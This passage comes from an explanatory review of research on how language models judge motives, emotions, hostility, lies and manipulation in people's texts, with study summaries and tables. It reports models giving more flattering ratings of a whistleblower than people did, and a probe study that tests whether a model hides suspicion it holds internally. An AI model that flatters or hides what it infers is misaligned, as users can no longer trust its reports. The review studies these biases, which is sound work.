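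Most of the models broadly agreed with people that reporting the fraud showed better character than staying silent, but disagreed with them about why someone would report it. In the smaller group, people saw no more desire to help others in a physician who reported the fraud than in one who stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 points), while every model saw more, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility towards the colleague in the physician who reported the fraud, by 0.66 points, while the models' differences ranged from −0.38 to +0.49.

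So these models gave more charitable ratings than people did, at least for someone who had done something admirable. The physician is fictional, so nobody can say whose ratings were right. The prompts also asked each model to answer as a member of the public of a given age and gender, so the ratings show how models imitate people, which may differ from what they would tell a user. Still, a model's ratings can match people's on whether someone is good but differ on what that person wanted, so tests of moral judgement are a poor substitute for tests of motive attribution.

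Blame is a better test of whether models neglect circumstances, because coercion and ignorance are standard excuses. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, gave 32 models stories that varied in whether someone acted freely, knew what would happen and could have prevented it. In one, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, not knowing that workers are inside one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building. A soldier who also knows carries out the order. The models rated how responsible and how blameworthy each person was, from "no" to "high".

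The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the human judges 58% of the time, averaged over four ways of prompting it. The researchers kept only questions on which two psychology experts agreed, so disagreement between them can't explain the other 42%. But the score doesn't show whether the models blamed too much or excused too much, because both errors lower it equally.

The researchers also found directions in the internal states of five small models that corresponded to features of the story, then shifted the states along those directions to see whether the verdict changed. Shifting them along the directions for whether the person had acted deliberately, or had a duty to prevent the harm, reliably changed the verdict in all five models. Using the direction for whether the person could have prevented the harm rarely did. This looks a little like neglect of circumstances, but the method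 may have been worse at finding that feature. Also, using the direction for whether the person had acted freely did change the verdict in all five models, though only at some depths.

### Discounting a paid recommendation

In the Castro experiment, a fact about the writer's situation should have weakened what readers inferred from the words. A salesperson's commission should likewise weaken what a customer infers from their praise for a product. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested whether models discount such praise, an ability they call motivational vigilance, in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025).

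The first experiment used a game about counting coloured dots. One player saw either advice the other chose to give or, by spying, the other's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved further towards answers they had spied on than towards advice, so they made some allowance for advice being misleading. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whether it was advice or a spied-on answer, while people moved about 35% of the way.

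The main benchmark compares models with an ideal listener, which Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) described in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. In this theory a speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward and their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (altruistic). The speaker is more likely to make a recommendation if a trusting listener's response to it would produce a higher joint reward. The vigilant listener infers from the recommendation how good the product probably is.

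Suppose a good flat is worth +5 to a buyer and a bad one −5, and the agent earns 4 on either. If λ is 0.8, the agent's joint reward for selling the bad flat is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 4 = −3.2, so the agent has a reason not to recommend it. If λ is 0.2, the joint reward is +2.2. An agent with this lower λ gains from recommending either flat, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the flat is good.

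Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four incentives. In separate conversations, each model rated how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option seemed. The researchers fed the trust and incentive ratings into the ideal listener and correlated its conclusions with the model's own.

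The correlations were high for GPT-4o (0.91), Llama 3.3-70B (0.88), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.85) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.79). They were lower for models trained to reason at length before answering, at about 0.7 for o3-mini and o1 and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. Chatbots are usually in the role of helping a user.

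The researchers then took 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models the same kinds of questions about the channel and the product. The correlations fell nearly to zero. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and eight of the increases were statistically significant, but the correlations stayed low. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the prompt for each model.

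| Model | Controlled scenarios (average) | YouTube | YouTube, told to consider motives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in real transcripts distracts the models, and the correlations were higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest. But part of the drop may come from the test itself, because every YouTube speaker was being paid to praise something. Incentives therefore probably varied much less than in the designed scenarios, and less variation lowers correlations. The researchers also mention that the models may have judged how knowledgeable the speaker was, which the ideal listener ignores. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

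In these experiments, the models are given a motive and judge how far to believe the words, but someone puzzling over a text message has to infer the motive from the words. The controlled scenarios state the incentive outright, so they show that the models could use a fact about a speaker's situation when given it, which Jones and Harris's students did only partly. They don't show that a model would think of an unstated circumstance, such as the bus, by itself.

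A high correlation doesn't mean that a model trusts people the right amount, either. The benchmark takes each model's own trust ratings as given, so a model that rated nearly everyone as selfish could still match the ideal listener perfectly. The added sentence about motives made the models' judgments more consistent, but the correlations don't measure whether it also made those judgments too suspicious. A user who tells a chatbot to think hard about a friend's motives could end up with a darker view of the friend.

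## Do models see more anger and hostility than authors felt?

To check whether models overestimate anger and hostility, researchers need authors to report their own feelings and motives. Researchers have collected such reports for emotions, but hardly ever for hostile motives.

In Li and colleagues' study, 123 American social media users labelled a total of 729 of their own posts, which were up to a year old. For each post, they ticked every emotion they believed it expressed from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". Six people then read each post and tried to name the author's emotions from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five models from 2024 did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5.

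Readers can make two kinds of mistake here. They can name an emotion the author didn't report, or miss one that the author did. Precision and recall measure these separately for each emotion:

precision = posts where reader and author both named it / posts where the reader named it

recall = posts where reader and author both named it / posts where the author named it

F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

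F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figures below are macro-averages, like the scores for the wildfire tweets, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers demographically like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

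The models did best overall, but only because of their higher recall. Suppose 20 out of 100 posts come from authors who report annoyance. A model with these average rates would identify about 26 authors as annoyed and be right about 10 of them. A reader who resembles the author would identify about 16 and be right about 6. The model finds more of the annoyed authors, but it also wrongly identifies 16 others, compared with the reader's 10. Most of the authors that either one identifies as annoyed reported no annoyance. The likelihood ratio of the verdict "annoyed" is about 2.5 for the model and 2.4 for the reader, so the two verdicts are about equally strong evidence.

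Dividing recall by precision roughly gives the number of emotions someone names for each one the author reported. The ratio is about 1.3 for the models and 0.8 for readers similar to the author, so the models named more emotions than the authors reported, while the readers named fewer. The models also almost never labeled a post neutral, meaning that it expressed no emotion. Authors marked 6.3% of their posts (46 posts) as neutral, compared with a little over 4% for human readers and 0.1%, or about one post, for the models' majority vote.

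Many of the extra feelings the models named were related ones, such as excitement on top of joy. When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven broad groups, the models' precision rose to 0.57 and their recall to 0.61. On the same rough measure, they therefore named hardly any more groups than the authors did. Their F1 was still only 0.54, so they often got even the broad group wrong.

These results don't show that models see too much *anger*. Anger was among the emotions on which both models and people agreed best with the authors, which Li and colleagues suggest is because authors express it more explicitly than most emotions. They also found that labels matched best when a post named the feeling, for example with "happy" or "thank you", and worst when it gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and a note of its species, and reported love, excitement and optimism.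 Many Reddit replies were also hard to interpret because the rest of the conversation was missing.

The study is also an imperfect guide to sparse texts because 56% of the posts included images, which the readers and models could see. The authors said what a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and some were looking back over months. The researchers judged 9.2% of the authors' labels to be clear mismatches with the post, but kept them because nobody can check from outside what an author felt. Most of those labels were for posts that the readers and models got badly wrong, so some apparent misreadings may be careless answers by authors.

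Agreement between models does little to help spot the mistakes. For a typical emotion, all five models gave the same answer on 84% of posts, but their agreement with the authors was low to fair.

### More disapproval than other readers see

Clearer evidence about anger comes from comparing models with readers instead of authors. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,000 Reddit comments that several people had labelled for emotion, and 2,000 sentences that other people had rated on scales such as unpleasant to pleasant. Each model judged every text 40 times, with different amounts of randomness, for a total of 640,000 answers.

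The repetition let the researchers compare the spread of answers as well as the most common one. Three people might label a sarcastic comment as amusement, annoyance and neutral, giving each label a share of one third. A model that answers "annoyance" all 40 times agrees with one of them but misses their disagreement. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. It would be 0.46 for the sarcastic comment. On the Reddit comments, the models' average gap ranged from 0.45 for Qwen3-8B to 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, had an average gap of 0.30, but it had the advantage of training on labels from the same collection.

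The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often the models and the readers chose each of four of the labels. A plus sign means the model chose the label more often.

| Model | Disapproval | Annoyance | Anger | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +18.2 | +9.7 | +7.2 | −12.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.6 | +10.5 | +4.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +27.0 | +1.0 | +13.2 | −14.3 |
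| Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +16.1 |

Three of the four models chose disapproval and annoyance too often and neutral too rarely, though Llama chose annoyance only slightly too often. The fourth, Qwen, chose neutral too often. It had the smallest average gap, which Inoshita and colleagues attribute to caution, because a model that often answers "neutral" avoids large errors without understanding the readers any better.

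Some of the surplus comes from the models picking more labels per comment. The researchers scaled the readers' shares to add up to 100% for each comment, but GPT-5.4-mini's differences from those shares add up to about +57 points over all 28 labels. This can't explain the whole surplus, because it would have raised every emotion, and GPT-5.4-mini chose gratitude, love and admiration slightly less often than readers did. The labels it added most were disapproval, annoyance, amusement and anger. Claude added amusement almost as much as disapproval, so the models also seem to label comments as amused when readers don't.

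A model can attribute more anger to authors than readers do without overestimating what the authors felt. Brady and colleagues found that readers overestimated outrage on political Twitter, so a model that attributed more anger than readers did there would be even further from what the authors felt. But readers can also miss anger, so a model that identifies it more often than they do might sometimes be right.

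The models were also poor at identifying ambiguous comments. Inoshita and colleagues measured how widely the readers' labels were spread for each comment, did the same for each model's 40 answers, and correlated the two. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. So whether a chatbot's answer changes when it is asked the same question many times reveals little about whether people would disagree. Remapping the models' scores to fit the readers' labels narrowed the gap between their distributions by up to 14%.

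*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why the spread of a model's answers is a poor guide to doubt. It examines the probabilities Llama 3 models gave each label while listing labels for a text. The larger and more heavily trained versions usually put nearly all the probability on one label, wrote it down, then did the same with the next. On one set of tweets, even when a model went on to name another emotion, the next label was not the one with the second-highest probability at the first step in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. A probability of 99% on "anger" at one of these steps therefore shows which word the model is about to write, not that the model is 99% sure the author was angry.

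As in Li and colleagues' study, the models did best with emotions that people name outright. For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated how often a model chose it for each comment with how often readers did. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, 0.51 to 0.66 for love, 0.30 to 0.36 for anger, and at most 0.15 for approval. The researchers advise against relying on a model without human checks for any emotion with a correlation below 0.3. For every model, that included annoyance, disapproval or both.

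On the second set of texts, the models were much better at judging how pleasant a sentence was than how calm or excited it was. That would make it easier to recognize an unfriendly message than to distinguish a disappointed sender from a furious one. "Fine. Do what you want." is even harder to interpret because its only word for a feeling is "fine".

### Hostile intentions

Someone can be angry without meaning any harm, so a model that labels too many texts "anger" isn't necessarily overestimating hostility. In people, the tendency to read hostile intent into ambiguous conduct is called hostile attribution bias. Much of the research on it goes back to work by Kenneth Dodge and Nicki Crick on aggressive children. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* describes one version of their test, in which children read ten stories about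 ambiguous situations. For each story, they choose among two hostile and two harmless explanations of what someone did, and say whether that person meant to be mean.

*The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Combs and colleagues, 2007) introduced a similar test for adults, designed to study paranoia. It has 15 short scenarios in which something unpleasant happens to the reader: five deliberate, five accidental and five ambiguous. In one, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. People taking the test write why they think it happened and what they would do about it. They also rate how deliberate it was, how angry they would be and how much they would blame the other person. Someone with a strong bias might write that the teenagers were mocking them, while someone else might assume one of them had told a joke.

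Combs and colleagues cite research suggesting that such biases are strongest when a situation offers few cues. If so, the bias would be strong when people read a bare text message. But a hostile answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Nothing in the scenario establishes why the teenagers laughed, so the questionnaire can only show that someone sees more hostility than other people do. A person whose neighbours really do mock them faces a higher base rate of hostility, and may be right more often than the average reader would be.

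Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, used two language models to score answers written by people with and without brain injuries. The models' scores agreed with those of trained human raters, particularly after further training on examples. But this only tests whether a model can recognise hostility in other people's answers. A model could correctly score "they were laughing at me" as hostile and still give that explanation when answering the questionnaire itself. No published study appears to have given a model the questionnaire and scored the model's own explanations.

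Two related experiments measured models' own reactions rather than the motives they attributed to others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, gave 200 model-driven agents and 200 people five stories, such as one about being left out of a close friend's party. They asked participants how rejected, disrespected and angry they would feel and whether they would want revenge, but never what the friend had intended. The agents' answers varied less than people's and were much more strongly correlated across questions. Myers and Gao, in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, gave six models everyday conflicts and measured how the models would respond.

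Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, came closer to testing intent. They had models write 604 short accounts of ambiguous encounters in which the other person's attitude towards the narrator could be good or bad. Eight other models then listed as many plausible explanations of that person's behaviour as they could. About 30% of the explanations were negative and 18% positive, with the rest neutral. "Negative" covered distress and bad luck as well as hostility, so "she'd had an awful day" would count. When the researchers looked only at the attitude towards the narrator, about 10% of explanations were negative and 18% positive. Two of the eight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, gave slightly more negative than positive explanations on this measure.

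Most of these models suggested that the other person was friendly more often than they suggested hostility. When the narrator first mentioned symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations rose to 39%, but explanations also became slightly kinder towards the narrator. The study has no human answers for comparison. Because the models had to list every explanation they could, it also can't show how much probability they assigned to each one.

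The most direct comparison with people suggests that models underestimate malice. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) reused Wu and Dreher's story about a physician who learns of a colleague's billing fraud. Ten models, including recent Claude models, rated how much the physician wanted to harm or humiliate others. When the physician reported the fraud, all ten gave lower ratings than people did, by 0.08 to 2.35 points on a six-point scale.

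The difference was larger when nobody supplied a list of motives. People read a similar story about an insurance employee and explained the employee's behaviour in their own words. Depending on what the employee did, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93% after the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge. With an unrelated sentence about moving an armchair, it was at most 7%.

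A single sentence of background can therefore shift this model's readings from charitable to suspicious. No human readers saw the version with the grudge, so it isn't clear whether the shift was too large. But a user who pastes in "Fine. Do what you want." and adds "she's been angry with me since Tuesday" supplies the same sort of background, which may be only the user's guess.

A model might also infer malice without reporting it, if it learned in training that accusing people is impolite. Wu and Shi tested this in Gemma with probes, which are simple detectors that each read one feature from a model's internal state. They trained the probes on short texts that stated a person's motive outright, then compared the probes' readings with the ratings Gemma was about to give. For intent to harm, the two didn't differ significantly, so the experiment found no hidden suspicion. For duty and concern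 for others, Gemma's ratings were higher than the probes' readings, so it seems to have exaggerated the physician's virtues. Probes can miss information that a model stores in another form, and the researchers could examine only Gemma.

Models can find too much disapproval in Reddit comments and still find too little malice in a whistleblower, because disapproving of something doesn't require wanting to hurt anyone. Reporting fraud is also admirable, which may make malice seem less likely. The whistleblower studies describe someone's actions from the outside, while a comment gives the author's own words. A model could therefore label "Fine. Do what you want." as annoyed, perhaps wrongly, and still tell the user that the sender meant no harm. There is no good evidence on whether models overestimate or underestimate hostile motives in real messages, because the whistleblower studies used invented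 situations, with no real person to ask what they had meant.

### Who gets misread

A model's error can be small on average but large for some authors. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 messages a 30% probability of being hostile, and 300 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated on these messages as a whole. But suppose one group of authors wrote 800 of the messages, including 280 hostile ones, and a second group wrote the other 200, including 20 hostile ones. The right probability would be 35% for the first group and 10% for the second. The model's estimate for the second group is three times the actual rate, and no test that pools all the messages will reveal this.

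A model can overestimate anger in a group whose ordinary wording resembles what other people write when they are annoyed. People who write in a dialect, in a second language or in the blunt style of some autistic writers could all be misread this way. A person who has learned few of English's softening phrases may write "Send it today" in any mood, so the phrase is little evidence that they are annoyed (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A model that learned what the phrase usually means from other writers will treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

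Li and colleagues' study bears on part of this, because it recorded the authors' age, gender and race. Individual readers who shared all three with the author identified the author's emotions slightly better than outsiders did, with an average F1 of 0.30 against 0.28. The difference was much larger when each group's labels were decided by majority vote. The similar readers then had a median F1 of 0.29, while the outsiders' vote didn't match any of the author's labels for at least half the posts. Voting exaggerates the difference because it drops any emotion that only one of the three readers notices.

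That comparison shows which readers do better, but it doesn't show which authors are misread most. There were between 33 and 66 posts for each combination of age, gender and race, which the researchers considered too few to compare the groups reliably. In the oldest age group, 44 to 59, all the authors were white. The study also didn't compare authors by dialect, first language or autism. To find out whether a model overestimates anger in a group's messages, researchers would need to have many authors from that group label their own texts, then count how often the model labels a text angry when its author reported no anger.

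In Li and colleagues' study, adding the author's age group, gender and race to the prompt barely improved the models' labels. The gain was statistically detectable, but the median F1 stayed at 0.40. Age, gender and race are weak clues to how a particular person writes, and a few of the author's earlier messages would be more informative.

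## Can models detect deceit or manipulation from text alone?

People are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled earlier experiments and found that people were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People believe most of what others tell them. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains this by proposing that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. The habit works because most messages are honest. If 95 of 100 messages are honest, a reader who believes all of them is right 95% of the time. The same reader would look gullible in an experiment where half the statements are lies, because they would be right only half the time.

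Truth bias is judging messages honest more often than they are, and lie bias is the opposite. A model that shows truth bias in the laboratory may just be applying a sensible base rate for everyday messages, but that base rate comes from outside the message. According to Levine's theory, people detect lies best through evidence and confessions, and a sparse text seldom contains either.

### Arguments that their authors don't believe

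A model could pass many lie-detection tests by checking facts, but a lie doesn't have to be false. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines deceit as a mismatch between what a writer claims and what they believe. By this definition, the same argument that the Earth is flat is honest if the writer believes it and deceptive if they think the Earth is round.

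DEFABEL consists of three sets of short arguments. For the first set, German speakers argued for a given claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then said whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 arguments, 643 of them deceptive. But people sometimes talk themselves into a claim by arguing for it, so the belief they report afterwards may not be the one they started with.

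For the second set (968 German arguments) and the third (804 English ones), participants therefore began by reading ten statements and choosing the one they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. Then they wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order, and reported their belief again. To motivate participants, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the arguments would appear in a public forum. The task resembles the Castro essays, except that here the researchers know what each participant really thought.

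Psychologists have proposed many signs of lying in text, such as writing less, avoiding "I", giving fewer details of time and place, and using more negative words. Velutharambath and colleagues measured cues of this kind and found no statistically significant correlation with deceit in any of the three datasets. In four older English datasets, some correlations were significant, but they were weak (about 0.3 at most) and inconsistent across datasets. For example, a score for authentic-sounding language correlated with honesty when people gave opinions on subjects such as abortion, but with deceit when they described their plans for the week.

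The researchers also tried three types of classifier: statistical models trained on the cues, BERT-family language models trained on the texts, and chatbots given only instructions. On arguments about new topics, all three types had macro-F1 scores close to 0.5, about the same as random guessing. On the first German set, every model did worse than guessing. Across eight prompts, some with examples, the chatbots' best scores were only 0.53 to 0.57, excluding a prompt that led one model to call every argument deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, were not substantially better. Newer models may read more carefully, but that can't help if honest and deceptive authors write the same things.

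The explanations given by Mistral, a small open model, suggest that it often treated a correct statement as an honest one. When an author who believed that camels store water in their humps argued that the humps contain fat, Mistral found no deception because the information was accurate. It also found none when an author who knew that the humps contain fat argued that they store water. It praised that author for correcting a misconception, so it wasn't checking facts reliably either.

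DEFABEL covers only one kind of deceit. Its participants had little at stake and were asked to persuade, so they may have written like debaters. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that lies told under pressure could leave more traces. But someone writing a deceptive text message usually has time to polish it, as the participants did. The DEFABEL arguments also averaged roughly 70 to 90 words, so the classifiers had far more text to analyze than a message like "Fine. Do what you want." would provide.

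### Why older tests look better

Other research seems more encouraging. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of studies and pooled the results of 3,653 text classifiers on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% on an even mix of lies and truths. If a classifier is equally often wrong about lies and truths, that accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9, so classifying a text as a lie would raise a 5% probability of deceit to 13%.

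Part of the difference from DEFABEL probably comes from how researchers collected the older texts. In one popular dataset, real guests wrote the honest hotel reviews and recruited writers wrote the fake ones. A classifier can separate the two kinds of review by learning how each group writes, without learning anything about lying. About 42% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used fake reviews, and only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

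Classifiers do worse on a different dataset, as expected if they learn the quirks of the one they trained on. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimate that classifiers are 76% accurate on a different dataset and 81% accurate on held-back parts of their training dataset. Large language models did no better than much older statistical methods. Velutharambath and colleagues found a larger difference between datasets, with a BERT-type model scoring close to 0.8 on one collection of opinion essays and about 0.5 on DEFABEL.

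Many of these classifiers also used base rates poorly. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of a dataset's texts belong to one class, the average classifier is right 83.6% of the time, which is less than the 90% it would score by always guessing the common class.

For a message from a stranger, accuracy is probably closer to chance than to 74%. More than three-quarters of the pooled classifiers were tested on texts from the same collection they were trained on. A chatbot reading one pasted message has no labelled examples of that sender's lies and truths to learn from.

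### Trusting in one test, suspicious in the next

A model that can barely tell lies from truths can still lean heavily towards one answer, and published results differ on which one. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that the models of that time judged 67% to 99% of statements true, depending on the prompt, compared with 59% to 64% for people. The models caught about 1% of lies with a neutral prompt and 45% when told that half the statements were lies.

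*The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) found the opposite bias in some settings. In its 12 studies, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people speaking. It judged 72% of speakers honest when they described their feelings about friends, but called more than three-quarters of those who denied cheating in an interrogation liars.

*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one study, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. On an even mix, that is an accuracy of 53%, much like a person's. But the model also labelled 80.5% of honest speakers as liars, so the label had a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 and was almost no evidence of lying. Accuracy falls sharply when most speakers are honest, because the model labels most of them as liars. In one test with a realistic share of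 liars, it was right 15.9% of the time. These were video and audio recordings, so the exact figures may not carry over to text.

Prompts can change the direction of error on text too. In the DEFABEL study, chatbots given a simple prompt judged most arguments honest. When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller models judged more arguments deceptive, especially Mistral. The larger models mostly judged arguments honest with either prompt.

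Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. One prompt was neutral, a second warned that the text might be deceptive, and a third gave the true share of fakes. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each of six models judged honest.

| Model | Neutral | Warned of possible deceit | Told that half are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
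| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 |

The models trained to reason before answering judged 59% of reviews honest on average, against 71% for the others. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a tendency to judge texts honest. But DeepSeek's reasoning model judged more reviews honest than its ordinary one did, so this explanation doesn't fit every model. o3 had the highest accuracy, 74.5%, but on the kind of review dataset where a model may score well by recognising who wrote a text rather than who lied.

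In the newest study, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) asked four models, including the 2026 models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge whether 700 written statements and transcripts were deceptive. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception. Half of the runs also included passages from the theory's literature, but accuracy was nearly the same with them (54.5%) as without them (54.6%). Because even the "baseline" runs included a summary, the study can't show how well the models would have done without any theory.

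The choice among the seven theories barely changed how well the models separated lies from truths, but it greatly changed how often they labeled statements as lies. The verifiability approach focuses on details that someone could check, while "details and complications" focuses on richness and awkward turns in the story. Interpersonal deception theory treats lying as a strategic exchange between two people.

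| Theory in the prompt | Judged true | Truths recognised | Lies caught | Likelihood ratio of "deceptive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 89% | 13% | 1.13 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 59% | 58% | 40% | 0.96 |
| Details and complications | 47% | 55% | 65% | 1.43 |
| Verifiability approach | 32% | 39% | 78% | 1.29 |

Over all seven theories, the models judged 58% of the statements true, which Markowitz and Levine describe as a truth bias. But 416 of the 700 statements (59.4%) were true, so the average doesn't show a truth bias, and it hides strong biases in both directions. Calling every statement true would have been slightly more accurate than the models were with even the best theory (58.8%).

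Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate and more trusting than the other three models. Results also depended on the material. On one set of interviews about cheating, accuracy ranged from 29% to 74% depending on the theory, largely because most interviewees were honest and some theories led the models to accuse them.

### How much is the verdict "deceptive" worth?

The same verdict from the same model can be much stronger evidence under one prompt than under another. Under the neutral prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 53 of the 100 fake hotel reviews and wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 honest ones, as calculated from its accuracy and the share of reviews it judged honest. Its "deceptive" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 3.8. After a warning about deceit, it caught about 80 of the fakes but flagged about 61 of the honest reviews, and the ratio fell to 1.3. If 5% of reviews were fake, a review judged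 "deceptive" would have a 17% chance of being fake under the neutral prompt and a 6% chance after the warning.

A user who asks "Is she lying to me?" may be giving the model a similar warning. If so, the answer partly reflects the user's own suspicion and gives them little reason to become more suspicious.

Accusations can be stronger evidence when they come from a model that rarely makes them. GPT-4.1 flagged only 16% of the fake reviews but just 2% of the honest ones, so a fake review was about 8 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. A flag that strong would still raise a 5% probability of deceit to only 30%. Raising it to 90% would take words that are 171 times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest author. Some texts do contain such evidence, such as a scam whose wording the model recognises, but tone and style don't seem to provide it.

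A model's confidence in a lie should therefore stay near the base rate unless the text contains something checkable, or unless someone has measured the model's errors with that prompt on that kind of text. (Games with hidden roles offer one way to measure such errors, and a later section covers them.)

### Manipulation, persuasion and rudeness

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines mental manipulation as using language to change or control what someone feels or perceives, for the manipulator's own benefit. It also describes manipulation as deceptive. Without that requirement, the definition would cover a lot of honest persuasion, such as a job applicant describing her strengths to improve an employer's opinion of her. The requirement excludes her because the employer knows what she wants and can weigh her reasons. This makes the definition more useful, but it also makes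 manipulation at least as hard to detect as deceit, since the reader has to work out what the speaker is hiding.

Manipulation also doesn't have to be immoral. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats identifying manipulation and judging its morality as separate steps. A friend who exaggerates a danger to get someone to see a doctor may be manipulating them for their own good. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this wouldn't count as manipulation because the friend gains nothing.

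Manipulation is also different from rudeness. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, point out that manipulators' individual sentences often sound harmless, while filters for toxic language look for rude or hateful ones. One of the dialogues that their readers judged free of manipulation contains the words "stupid cow". Emotional tone doesn't distinguish manipulative dialogues from the rest either. When Wang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on their dialogues, joy and anger were the most common emotions in both groups.

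### Film scripts, reality shows and web videos

Wang and colleagues built MentalManip, a dataset of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. To find candidates, they searched for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative talk, including one derived from "It's fine, nobody cares about me anyway". They also asked GPT-4 to flag manipulative dialogues. When they checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged, they judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative.

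Three students then judged each candidate. Their agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. About 70% of the dialogues in the final dataset count as manipulative, a far higher share than in ordinary conversation.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. Five student readers judged half of them manipulative (kappa 0.429). The paper's system, also named SELF-PERCEPT, prompts a model twice. The model first lists what each person says and does, including any mismatch between the two. It then infers the attitudes behind this behaviour and identifies which of 11 manipulation techniques, if any, the person used.

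With GPT-4o, the system Khanna and colleagues tested named manipulation techniques correctly 42% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. Naming the techniques is harder than answering yes or no, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones below. Precision rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so about seven in ten of the techniques it named were still wrong, and recall fell from 0.32 to 0.20. It therefore made fewer false accusations partly by missing more manipulation. Khanna and colleagues emphasise an improvement in F1, but the score they report (0.37) is higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible if they averaged all three in the same way.

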